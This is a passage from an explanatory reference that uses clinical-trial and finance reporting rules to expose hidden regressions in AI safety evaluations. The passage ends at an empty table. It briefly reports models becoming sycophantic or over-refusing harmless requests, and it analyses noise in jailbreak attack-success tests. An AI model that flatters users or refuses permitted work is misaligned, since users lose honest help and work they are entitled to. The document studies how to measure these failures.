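In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise after registration had become routine, and tried to get the record corrected. They checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a checklist for reporting trials. CONSORT lets investigators change their outcomes as long as they disclose it, and the team counted any disclosed change as correct.

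Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The team sent a letter about each.

| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, online | Editors warned readers not to rely on the team's assessments |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online | Corrected one trial |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | Called the letters repetitive and too vague |
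| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average | Left the trials' authors to reply |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | Said it had never required CONSORT and lacked space |

The 87% includes minor cases, since one missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count. Only 13 trials (19%) left out a primary outcome altogether. Across all the trials, the articles correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them.

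Those additions weaken the argument about space but don't refute it. Trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had about 18 planned secondary outcomes each. They left out 214 in total and added 63 undeclared ones, so dropping the new outcomes would have made room for less than a third of the missing ones (this reference's arithmetic). The journal that refused every letter had the best record on primary outcomes, reporting 27 of 28 correctly. The *BMJ*, which published every letter, reported one of four correctly, but from only three trials.

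Goldacre and colleagues were a party to the dispute they were judging, but they published their coding of every outcome, and critics found two errors among 756 discrepancies. The *Annals* editors objected that registries are often vague or out of date and that protocols are a better guide. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial, so outsiders could not have followed that advice.

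A private plan doesn't help readers in AI safety either, because they can't tell whether the developer changed which tests it counted as important after the results came in. Someone also has to compare each paper with its plan. This took the team between one and seven hours per trial, which is more than most reviewers would spend.

### Registering an experiment that takes an afternoon

A drug trial may need five years and thousands of patients, so hardly anyone could run one in secret and register it afterwards. A safety researcher can fine-tune a small model, run ten benchmarks, and then register the plan, all in one day, so the registration date shows that the plan was written before the paper but not that it was written before the experiments.

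Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a defence that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If the researcher then registers a version that showed a gain and reports its score on the same prompts, the result will match the plan but give no evidence that the defence works.

The plan is more useful if it covers data that don't exist yet. Another group could write new test prompts after the registration date, or the researcher could promise to retrain the model with new random seeds. The version that succeeded by luck would then have only a 5% chance of succeeding again. Machine learning experiments are quick to run, which weakens registration but also makes this remedy practical. Repeating a five-year medical trial to check for a fluke would not be.

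Developers of the largest models are more like drug companies, because a full training run is expensive and each model launches once. A company could publish its list of safety tests before training ends and report the result of every test in the system card. It would need to publish the list before testing any early versions of the model, because those scores give a good idea of the final ones.

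A safety paper would often need two primary outcomes, since a lower attack success rate means little without the over-refusal rate. The rule about declaring changes also applies to safety papers. Authors can have good reasons to drop a benchmark, such as finding that its answer key is wrong, and they can explain this in one sentence.

### Favourable wording of null results

Investigators who report the planned outcome can still steer readers away from it. Boutron and colleagues, in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), call this "spin", which they define as reporting that highlights a treatment's benefits, or distracts readers, when the primary outcome showed no significant difference. Investigators' reporting counts as spin "whatever their motive", so a reader can identify it without guessing what they intended.

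*Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* summarises a study by Boutron and colleagues of 205 trials published in December 2006. The primary outcome was non-significant in 72 of them. Of those 72, 68% had spin in the abstract and 61% had it in the main text. A third of the abstracts had a high level of spin in their conclusions.

The wording affects expert readers too. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment in which Boutron and colleagues gave 300 clinicians the abstract of a cancer trial with a non-significant primary outcome. The half who read a version with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial than the half who read one without, although many of the 300 had run or reviewed trials.

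Most safety papers can't have spin in this strict sense, because they have no primary outcome to distract from. An author who leads with the one measure that improved has not departed from any plan. Olteanu and colleagues treat clear communication of findings and sound inference from them as separate kinds of rigour, and a paper can easily have one without the other. For example, a paper can include a complete results table but draw the unsupported conclusion in its abstract that "our method makes models safer". If authors had to name a primary outcome, reviewers could at least check that the abstract gives that result first.

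### Several events counted as one

A composite outcome combines two or more kinds of event. If the composite is "death, heart attack or hospital admission", a patient who has any of the three counts as one case. Investigators use composites because more patients have at least one of the events than have any particular one, so a smaller trial can detect a difference. Investigators also use them to avoid choosing a single outcome or correcting for testing several.

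A chatbot test can have the same drawback. Suppose it counts a conversation as unsafe if the model is rude or gives dangerous instructions, and no conversation contains both. In 1,000 conversations, the old model is rude in 100 and gives dangerous instructions in 5. The new model is rude in 60 and gives dangerous instructions in 15. The total number of unsafe conversations falls from 105 to 75, a 29% improvement, even though the number with dangerous instructions triples.

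*Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials* (Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 40 trials from 2008 whose primary outcome was a composite.

| Problem | Trials |
|---|---|
| The events were not of similar importance | 28 of 40 |
| No reliable figures for both the composite and its components | 16 of 40 |
| The definition changed between the abstract, methods and results | 13 of 40 |
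| The investigators created the composite after the trial began or ended | 4 of 40 |
| Only the composite was significant, but the abstract implied a benefit on its most important component | 11 of 16 |

Twenty trials combined death with hospital admission, or with procedures that require admission, into a single outcome. In one trial, a composite of death or non-fatal heart attack improved significantly while deaths rose significantly. In another, the investigators reported no significant difference in the most important outcome (*p* = 0.192). Cordoba and colleagues recalculated this as *p* = 0.046, and the difference was an increase in deaths.

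Some papers made the components impossible to recover. One trial listed only each patient's first event, so if a patient had a skin complication and later died, the table left out the death. An automated safety test has the same flaw if it stops a conversation at the first violation. It may record a rude remark in the second turn and miss dangerous instructions that the model would have given in the tenth.

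The remedy is to report each component in its own row. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* encourages authors to do this. But *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials*, a review of trials in leading journals, found that only 65% of the trials with composite outcomes reported every component in full. Safety researchers have less excuse for leaving components out, because they can run another thousand test prompts for very little money, while a cardiologist can't produce more heart attacks to study separately. The exception is behaviour so rare that even a large test produces only a handful of cases.

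### Rosiglitazone and heart failure

Reporting every component of a composite outcome doesn't reveal a harm the composite leaves out. The DREAM trial (2006) tested whether rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, could prevent diabetes in people with raised blood sugar. Its primary outcome was a composite of developing diabetes or dying. The figures below come from a summary in *Effect of Sitagliptin and Metformin on Prediabetes Progression to Type 2 Diabetes*, the protocol for a later trial. DREAM followed 5,269 people for a median of three years.

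| Outcome | Rosiglitazone | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death (the composite) | 306 (11.6%) | 686 (26.0%) |
| Return to normal blood sugar | 1,330 (50.5%) | 798 (30.3%) |
| Heart failure | **14 (0.5%)** | **2 (0.1%)** |

The drug prevented one case of the composite for about every seven people who took it, and caused one extra case of heart failure for about every 220. In relative terms, it cut the composite by 55% and made heart failure seven times as common (this reference's arithmetic, assuming groups of equal size). A report could make the drug look very good or very dangerous, depending mostly on whether it gave relative or absolute changes.

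Adding heart failure to the composite would not have revealed the harm. It would have added at most the 14 people on rosiglitazone who developed heart failure, bringing the total to 320 cases, still less than half the number on placebo. Readers could see the harm because DREAM reported heart failure in its own row.

Sixteen cases are too few to estimate the size of the risk. *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs, cites a meta-analysis of four rosiglitazone trials with 14,291 participants, which found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart failure (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.9 times). Inconclusive harm data are worth printing because later analyses can combine them. Three extra harmful answers in a small category of one safety paper are weak evidence, but similar results from ten papers might together be good evidence of a regression.

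### Fixing the largest acceptable loss

Investigators often want to show that a new treatment is no worse than the old one, perhaps because it is cheaper or easier to take. Before the trial, they set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they will accept. The new treatment passes only if the confidence interval excludes any loss bigger than that margin, so a non-significant difference isn't enough.

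Suppose a developer decides that a new model's over-refusal rate may be at most two percentage points higher than the old model's. If each model answers *n* harmless prompts, and *a* and *b* are the old and new rates, the model passes when:

(*b* − *a*) + 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*) < 2 points

The table applies this rule to some invented results (the intervals are this reference's arithmetic).

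| Old rate | New rate | Prompts per model | Change and 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 5.5% | 200 | +0.5 (−3.9 to +4.9) | Inconclusive |
| 5.0% | 5.5% | 1,000 | +0.5 (−1.5 to +2.5) | Inconclusive |
| 5.0% | 5.5% | 3,000 | +0.5 (−0.6 to +1.6) | Passes |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 10,000 | +1.2 (+0.6 to +1.8) | Passes, but significantly worse |
| 5.0% | 9.0% | 3,000 | +4.0 (+2.7 to +5.3) | Fails |

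In the top two rows, a developer could truthfully report "no significant regression", but claiming that the models are "on par", as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, would require the evidence in the third row. The fourth row is a real regression that the developer had decided in advance to tolerate, and a good abstract would mention both the regression and that decision. If both models have a true refusal rate of 5%, the developer needs about 1,900 prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing. Giving both models the same prompts would usually reduce that number.

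This rule carries over to safety papers better than any other from medicine, because the arithmetic is the same and prompts are easy to produce. It has weaknesses that carry over too.

One difficulty is choosing the margin. All the trials in the HIV review had a margin set in advance, but most of the trial reports gave no reason for the choice, and most of the reasons given were not well grounded. A reasonable margin for over-refusal depends on what users lose with each refusal. A margin in percentage points can also be far too generous when the starting rate is low. If the starting rate is 1%, a two-point margin would let over-refusal almost triple.

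A weak test can hide differences between models. If the harmless prompts are so bland that neither model refuses any, the models will look equivalent even if they treat borderline requests very differently. Small losses can also add up if each new model passes the test while refusing slightly more harmless prompts than the last, so developers should compare each one with a fixed older model as well.

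Finally, a non-inferiority result for a composite has the same problems as any other composite result. Regulators asked for a long-term study of rosiglitazone's safety for the heart, which became the RECORD trial. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that the trial compared rosiglitazone with other drugs in 4,447 patients, using a composite of cardiovascular death or hospital admission. The hazard ratio, roughly the event rate on rosiglitazone divided by the rate on the other drugs, was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16), so rosiglitazone passed the non-inferiority test. But *PPARγ and Its Role in Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that heart failure was more common among patients who took rosiglitazone. The result for heart attacks was inconclusive, with an interval from 20% fewer heart attacks to 63% more.

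### What CONSORT 2025 asks for

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current 30-item checklist, which governs what a trial report must contain rather than how to run the trial. The 2001 version had only one item on harms, and *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* explains that evidence of poor and unbalanced reporting led to a separate harms extension in 2004. The extension's 2022 update asks authors to include harms in the abstract and objectives, define harm outcomes in advance, and explain how they identified harms they had not planned to measure. The 2025 checklist includes several of these requirements.

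The items most relevant to hidden regressions would apply to a safety paper roughly as follows.

| CONSORT 2025 item | Equivalent in a safety paper | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Registry, number and date | A dated public list of planned tests | The authors may already have run them |
| Important changes, including unplanned outcomes, with reasons | Benchmarks added or dropped since the plan | Little, if there was a plan |
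| Result, effect size and precision for every primary and secondary outcome | The full table, with confidence intervals | Retraining adds variation that an interval based on prompts leaves out |
| Both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes | "From 2% to 1%, a fall of one point or 50%" | Nothing |
| How the investigators defined and looked for harms | Which side effects the authors tested for, and how | Nothing |
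| All harms or unintended events in each group | Every measure that got worse | A model doesn't report its own symptoms |

The last row is the hardest to transfer to machine learning. A patient who develops a rash will tell the doctor even if nobody thought to ask about rashes, but researchers will learn that a fine-tuned model has become more flattering only if they test for it or people use it. CONSORT distinguishes between systematic and non-systematic ways of finding harms. In the GPT-4o episode, the expert testers' feeling that something was slightly off was a non-systematic harm report, and the launch table had no place for it.

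Requiring authors to report both absolute and relative effects would add only about six words, and it would have clarified several of the headline claims in this reference, including the safety pretraining results.

### Keeping the losers in the average

Investment managers can also report results selectively. Suppose a manager runs ten client accounts with the same strategy. Eight gain 8% in a year, and two lose 12% and their owners close them. The average return is 4%, but the manager can advertise 8% by counting only the accounts that are still open.

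The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, forbids this in its voluntary code, the Global Investment Performance Standards. A firm that claims to comply must put every real, fee-paying account it is free to manage into at least one composite. In finance, a composite is a group of accounts with the same strategy, not a combination of different events. Closed accounts stay in the record for the period when they were open, and the firm can't redefine a composite retroactively. If a composite has six or more accounts over a full year, the firm must also show how widely their returns varied.

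For a safety paper, the equivalent of an account is a training run, a model or a benchmark. The authors would define a group, such as "every model we trained with this method", and report the average and spread for the whole group. A developer that tried 27 variants of a model would have to include all 27 scores. Registration works badly when authors have already seen their results, but this approach would still work as long as everything they looked at goes into the table.

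Complete reporting is harder to prove in machine learning than in finance. An investment account has a client who knows that it exists and a bank that holds the money, while a failed training run may leave no trace outside the laboratory. Readers would have to trust the authors' logs, except where an outside platform does the testing and can publish how many variants each developer submitted. Early debugging runs would also need an exemption, like the one for investment accounts whose owners restrict what managers can buy, and authors could apply it too broadly. The average can also hide an account that lost 12%, which is why the spread across accounts matters.

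### Do the rules change behaviour?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides evidence for registration. It covers 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
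| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Significant harm on the primary outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate of 57% (this reference's arithmetic).

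This fits the theory that registration stopped researchers from picking outcomes, but it doesn't prove it. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't claim a causal effect. Other changes could also explain the result: ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving new drugs less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing its trials. They rule out some other explanations more convincingly. The share of trials with a placebo barely changed, and nearly all the later trials had some industry support, which should have made positive results more common.

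Registration made omitted primary outcomes much easier to discover, but the two audits of outcomes do not clearly show that it made them rarer. In the Danish trials, 20 of the 76 protocols that named a primary outcome (26%) had one that never appeared in print. In the five leading journals two decades later, the figure was 13 of 67 (19%). The confidence interval for the improvement runs from −7 to 21 percentage points (this reference's arithmetic), and the audits differed in their journals and methods.

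Registering a trial in advance may reduce spin in how its results are described. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* examined 78 acupuncture trials with non-significant primary outcomes. The abstract's conclusion contained spin in 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance (48%) and in 17 of the 26 never registered (65%). With so few trials, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −9 to 43 percentage points (this reference's arithmetic). Investigators who register their trials may also be more careful to begin with.

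On checklists, Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT did better on 25 of 27 checklist items than trials in other journals, though here too the reason may be that better papers go to better journals. All five journals in the COMPare study were listed as endorsing CONSORT, but one denied ever having required compliance. Endorsement seems to improve reporting somewhat but leave it well short of the checklist's requirements.

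Reporting of harms remains particularly poor. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* scored eight trials against the 2022 harms checklist. The median trial met 50% of the items and the best met 64%. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* found that only 14 of 58 trials of nose surgery adequately defined their outcomes for both benefits and harms in advance, and only 10 had an abstract that properly summarised both. Seven of the eight MDMA papers were published before the checklist, so these scores show how far ordinary practice is from the standard but not whether the standard has failed.

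Almost all of this evidence compares papers that followed a rule with papers that didn't, and the two groups differ in other ways. AI conferences receive thousands of submissions at once, so they could produce better evidence by asking a random half of their authors to list every measure that got worse. Readers who don't know which half a paper came from could then check whether its abstract leaves out regressions.

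## Reporting standards proposed for AI evaluations

AI researchers have begun to write their own reporting standards. A standard helps with hidden regressions only if it requires authors to reveal them. Three cases from earlier sections can be used to test whether a standard does this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card showed a 7.5-point drop on extremism without giving the number of prompts. In a study of Qwen 3, average over-refusal stayed flat while results on four of the five tests in that average got worse. Before the GPT-4o update, none of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

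*Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Roughly half tested something abstract, such as "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. Better reporting can't fix that second problem, because a confidence interval around a harmlessness score is little use to readers who don't know what counts as harmless.

### Noise at each stage of a safety test

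*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) looks for noise at each stage of a jailbreak test, from choosing the prompts to judging the answers.

| Stage | What varies | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Most datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts | If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval is 42% to 58% |
| Attack | Details such as the chat template and numerical precision | The same attack on the same Llama 3.1 model succeeded 71% to 85% of the time |
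| Judging | Which AI judge decides whether an answer is harmful | Two popular judges differed by up to 25% on some attacks and 24% on some models |

The middle row includes only set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. An author who happened to test the original model at the 85% setting and the defended model at the 71% setting would report a 14-point gain even if the defence had no effect.

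Judging errors build up when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as harmful, independently each time, then 50 safe answers to one prompt have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Wording can also sway AI judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 of them and found that apologetic language alone could skew their preferences about which answers were safer by up to 98%. A method that teaches a model to apologise might therefore appear to make it safer.

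Beyer and colleagues found that papers on defences rarely report over-refusal thoroughly, and many test only general capabilities. They recommend always reporting safety and over-refusal together. This is probably the easiest proposal in this section to follow, and it would expose one of the most common regressions.

### STREAM and three model reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. The team came from organisations including METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report can meet each one fully, partly or not at all.

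Under the criteria proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, developers must report the number of test items, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. They must also report results under other important test conditions or state that they tried none, which McCaslin and colleagues think may discourage cherry-picking. If OpenAI had followed these rules for its extremism test, readers would know how many prompts the reported drop was based on.

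In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, a higher score is usually worse for safety because it indicates more knowledge of dangerous work. STREAM's preferred baseline is the performance of human experts rather than that of the previous model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if developers compare models only with one another, a series of small increases can obscure how capable the latest model has become. That is a good reason to include human scores, but readers also need the previous model's score to see what changed.

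*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 applicable criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. None of the reports met the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The developers often left out different things. On a virology test that all three used, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

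The same virology test shows how a change of format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI asked for the single correct answer to each question, and both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to pick out every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting. STREAM requires developers to disclose departures from a test's usual method, but SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out.

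All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison can't show whether the standard changes what developers disclose. The reviewers all helped write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. STREAM's main gap is that it covers only the evaluations a developer chooses to report, so a company could meet every criterion while leaving out the test with the worst result.

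### Checklists for research papers

REFORMS, which Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues published in 2024, is a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning in fields such as medicine and social science. It asks researchers to state every metric they used to compare models, justify their baselines and report uncertainty. The question about baselines would have been useful in the early work on sparse autoencoders. But REFORMS is mainly for studies that predict something, such as who will develop a disease, and it doesn't require researchers to look for side effects.

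The NeurIPS paper checklist is widely used because authors must submit it with their papers to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. It grew out of a 2019 reproducibility checklist, which McCaslin and colleagues call perhaps the most successful standard of its kind. Authors answer whether the abstract's claims match the results and whether they report error bars, and they can answer "no" if they give a reason. Under the guidelines, they should also disclose whether the project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. This disclosure can alert readers to unreported experiments, but it doesn't show whether any of them found a regression.

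An author could honestly answer "yes" to the question about the abstract if every claim in it was true, even if it left out a regression. It would be harder to satisfy a more specific question, such as "Which measure got worse by the most, and does the abstract mention it?"

### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a format for a short summary of each model. The summary lists the languages and input types that developers tested, then gives the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for each capability and safety result. It also has space for outside risk assessments.

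The example card for OLMo 2, an open model, gives nine capability results but only one safety score, 80.6, for a whole suite of tests. That single score could hide a regression on one of the tests. The example card for a small Qwen 3 model has "N.A." in every safety cell, so readers can at least see that there is no safety result. Neither card has a column for an earlier model or a confidence interval.

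In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) describe a public website they built instead of another form to fill in. The team belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, and drew on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 practitioners. Their software gathers published results and flags missing details, such as the settings needed to rerun a test. By June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. On the website, the coalition invites readers to report wrong or missing numbers and keeps a record of corrections.

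The most useful feature for finding regressions is a hierarchy that links each overall score to the benchmarks, subsets and metrics behind it. When an average is flat, a reader can look for parts that got worse, if someone published those scores. The website also compares scores from different organisations and flags gaps above 5%, but this fixed threshold doesn't account for sample size.

What Ghosh and colleagues found about current reporting is discouraging:

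- At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of results.
- For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields were filled in.
- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks.
- None of the benchmarks had a link to a preregistered plan.

Their reported rate of disagreement also depends on the denominator. The gap exceeded the threshold in 7.2% of pairs with scores from more than one party, and in 51.9% of the 181 groups of scores that came from more than one organisation and used the same metric. The introduction gives only the larger figure, while the results section gives both.

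The software can't collect an evaluation that a developer ran but never reported. Ghosh and colleagues left out fields that published documents can't fill, because they thought extra forms would discourage people from using the system. They leave decisions made before and during testing to other records, such as preregistration. This makes the website practical to run, but the absence of a regression there is weak evidence that none occurred.

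### Statistics for small tests and AI judges

Guidance on what to report often leaves out how to calculate it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from the Canadian government, recommends that evaluators document their metrics, datasets and methods. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a free program that chooses a suitable statistical method for a spreadsheet of results. It is designed for tests with fewer than 100 items and does not report statistics for fewer than 15.

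Arawjo recommends giving a confidence interval for the difference between two models and testing both on the same items where possible. Suppose an old model refuses 4 of 60 harmless prompts and a new one refuses 11. If researchers treat these as separate samples, Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.10, so they might report no significant regression. But suppose both models saw the same prompts, and the new one refused eight that the old one answered and answered only one that the old one refused. If the models were equally cautious, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so comparing them prompt by prompt shows a significant regression (this reference's arithmetic).

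Arawjo also warns against running statistical tests directly on an AI judge's scores, even when the judge usually agrees with people. With a judge that had "substantial agreement" with human raters, one of Arawjo's demonstrations produced a finding that looked highly significant but was false. The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the answers and use it to estimate the judge's bias. In its simplest form:

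corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the checked sample)

For example, suppose a judge marks 12% of an old model's answers as harmful and 8% of a new model's. People then check 100 of the new model's answers and find 12 harmful ones, where the judge marked seven. The corrected rate is 8% + (12% − 7%) = 13%. If the judge was accurate for the old model, the rate of harmful answers may have risen rather than fallen. With only 100 checked answers, the corrected rate is uncertain and needs its own interval.

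### Reporting signed changes

A protocol from July 2026 goes further by fixing a list of side effects to check. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, studied what happens when developers fine-tune a model on a selected part of a dataset. They compared several selection rules with random selection, using a Llama 3.1 model and the same amount of training data each time. The protocol covers eight aspects of behaviour, including truthfulness, sycophancy and both kinds of refusal. For each measure:

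signed change = (new result − baseline result)/*σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the baseline's results across training runs with different random seeds. A change of +2 therefore means that the result rose by twice the usual variation between runs. Keeping the sign stops a rise on one measure from looking the same as a fall. Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing all eight changes with confidence intervals, along with an index that counts extra over-refusal against a method:

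safety index = signed change in harmful requests refused − signed change in harmless requests refused

They give refusal rates but not the index or the variation between runs, so the last two columns below use invented values of *σ*. One column sets *σ* to one point for both measures, and the other doubles it to two points for harmless requests.

| How researchers chose the training data | Refused harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Index, *σ* = 1 and 1 | Index, *σ* = 1 and 2 |
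|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (the baseline) | 81.2% | 9.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Examples the model found hard | 76.9% | 11.3% | −6.0 | −5.2 |
| Examples rated high in quality | 85.1% | 14.4% | −0.9 | +1.5 |
| A diverse set of examples | 82.3% | 10.4% | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Zeng and colleagues' method | 81.9% | 10.5% | −0.2 | +0.3 |

Choosing high-quality examples increased over-refusal by half, from 9.6% to 14.4%. Whether this is an overall gain or loss on the index depends on *σ*. The index is itself an aggregate, so a large enough gain on harmful requests can outweigh an over-refusal regression, even though Zeng and colleagues write that the index prevents a method from hiding such a regression in an aggregate.

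Dividing by *σ* gives measures hidden weights, much as dividing by a baseline does. Measures that vary little between runs count for more. Zeng and colleagues also used only three seeds. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it, assuming normal variation (this reference's arithmetic).

Another of Zeng and colleagues' summary figures is hard to reconcile with its definition. They define "drift" as the square root of the sum of the eight squared changes, and report a value of 0.42 for hard examples. Unless they gave the measures weights below one, no measure can have moved by more than 0.42 standard deviations. The 4.3-point fall in refusals of harmful requests would then be well within ordinary variation, although they describe the differences as reproducible.

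### Which regressions would the standards expose?

The table below applies each proposal to the three cases from the start of this section, ignoring its official scope.

| Proposal | GPT-5.5: no sample size or interval | Qwen 3: regressions inside an average | GPT-4o: no sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Yes | No | No |
| REFORMS | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| NeurIPS checklist | Yes, unless the authors justify leaving out error bars | No | No |
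| EvalCards | No | No | No |
| Evaluation Cards | No | Yes, because the authors published all five tests | No |
| Signed changes | Yes | No, if over-refusal is still one average | Yes |

Only the signed-change protocol would have caught the sycophancy problem, because sycophancy is on its list. The other proposals mostly govern how researchers report the tests they chose to run. But no fixed list can cover every way a model might get worse, and developers may train their models to do well on whatever is listed.

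### Objections to reporting standards

Fuller reporting need not take much space. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and found that authors can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences. A table of 40 measures fits on about one appendix page. Space is tight only in the abstract, where one clause about the largest regression is enough.

Computing costs are a more serious problem. With its default settings, the attack in Beyer and colleagues' experiment runs the model 256,000 times for each prompt, so a university group may be unable to afford to test thousands of prompts. But over-refusal tests need only one answer per prompt, so they take much less computing than most attacks. Publishing a result that researchers already have takes almost no extra work. Beyer and colleagues also point out that when papers use small, inconsistent samples, later researchers have to rerun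 every baseline. They suggest releasing new datasets with a small standard subset for experiments and using the full set for headline claims.

Researchers can also stop testing once they have enough data. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for AI programming tools in which researchers keep testing until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. Measuring a rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 prompts if the rate is 5%, but about 2,400 if it is 50% (this reference's arithmetic). The stopping rule must depend on the width of the interval, because an author who stops as soon as the result looks good will exaggerate the gain. The standard also requires authors to state whether higher or lower is better, which makes it slightly easier to find losses in a long table.

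Authors may fill in a checklist without thinking. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found that nine discussed their limitations but only one met its criterion for complete reporting. One person coded the papers, so these figures are rough, but they fit the idea that authors add a standard paragraph more readily than inconvenient results. Checklists should therefore require numbers that a reviewer can compare with the results. McCaslin and colleagues similarly replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how a test was developed, with specific ones about who wrote the test questions and whether anybody checked the answers.

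Standards could also delay warnings about urgent risks, but a warning needs less evidence than a claim of safety. One working attack shows that a model can fail, provided someone has checked that the answer is really dangerous. Somebody who discovers that a simple prompt makes a popular chatbot explain how to build a weapon should therefore tell the developer without first spending a month on confidence intervals. A claim that a new method makes models safer covers many prompts and many kinds of harm, and it is seldom too urgent to wait for a table of results. If some details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM lets developers leave them out as long as an independent organisation has seen them and vouches for them.

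Beyer and colleagues themselves give the best defence of current practices. Small datasets let researchers test ideas quickly and cheaply, and 50 prompts are enough to show that a very strong attack works. Image generation advanced rapidly despite flaws in its usual metrics, and AI judges are improving. On this view, strict standards might slow progress without changing which ideas succeed.

This justification works better for gains than for regressions. Researchers usually design a method to have a large effect on one measure, but its side effects on others may be small. Suppose they test a defence on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. If attack success falls from 60% to 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 22 to 58 points, so the gain is clear. If over-refusal rises from 4% to 10%, the interval runs from a 4-point improvement to a 16-point loss (both intervals were calculated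 for this reference). Fifty harmless prompts are far too few to reliably detect that 6-point rise, which would annoy many users.

Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to reject papers that ignore reporting standards, and they prefer rules written for each subfield. For papers on defences, the most important rule could be a requirement to include a single table.

### A minimal reporting table

The table below is for an invented defence. Its authors listed six measures before testing and set a non-inferiority margin for each (see "What medicine and finance require of those who report results"). Each interval is calculated as if the two models' answers were independent.

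| Measure and better direction | Items per model | Old | New | Change in points (95% confidence interval) | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
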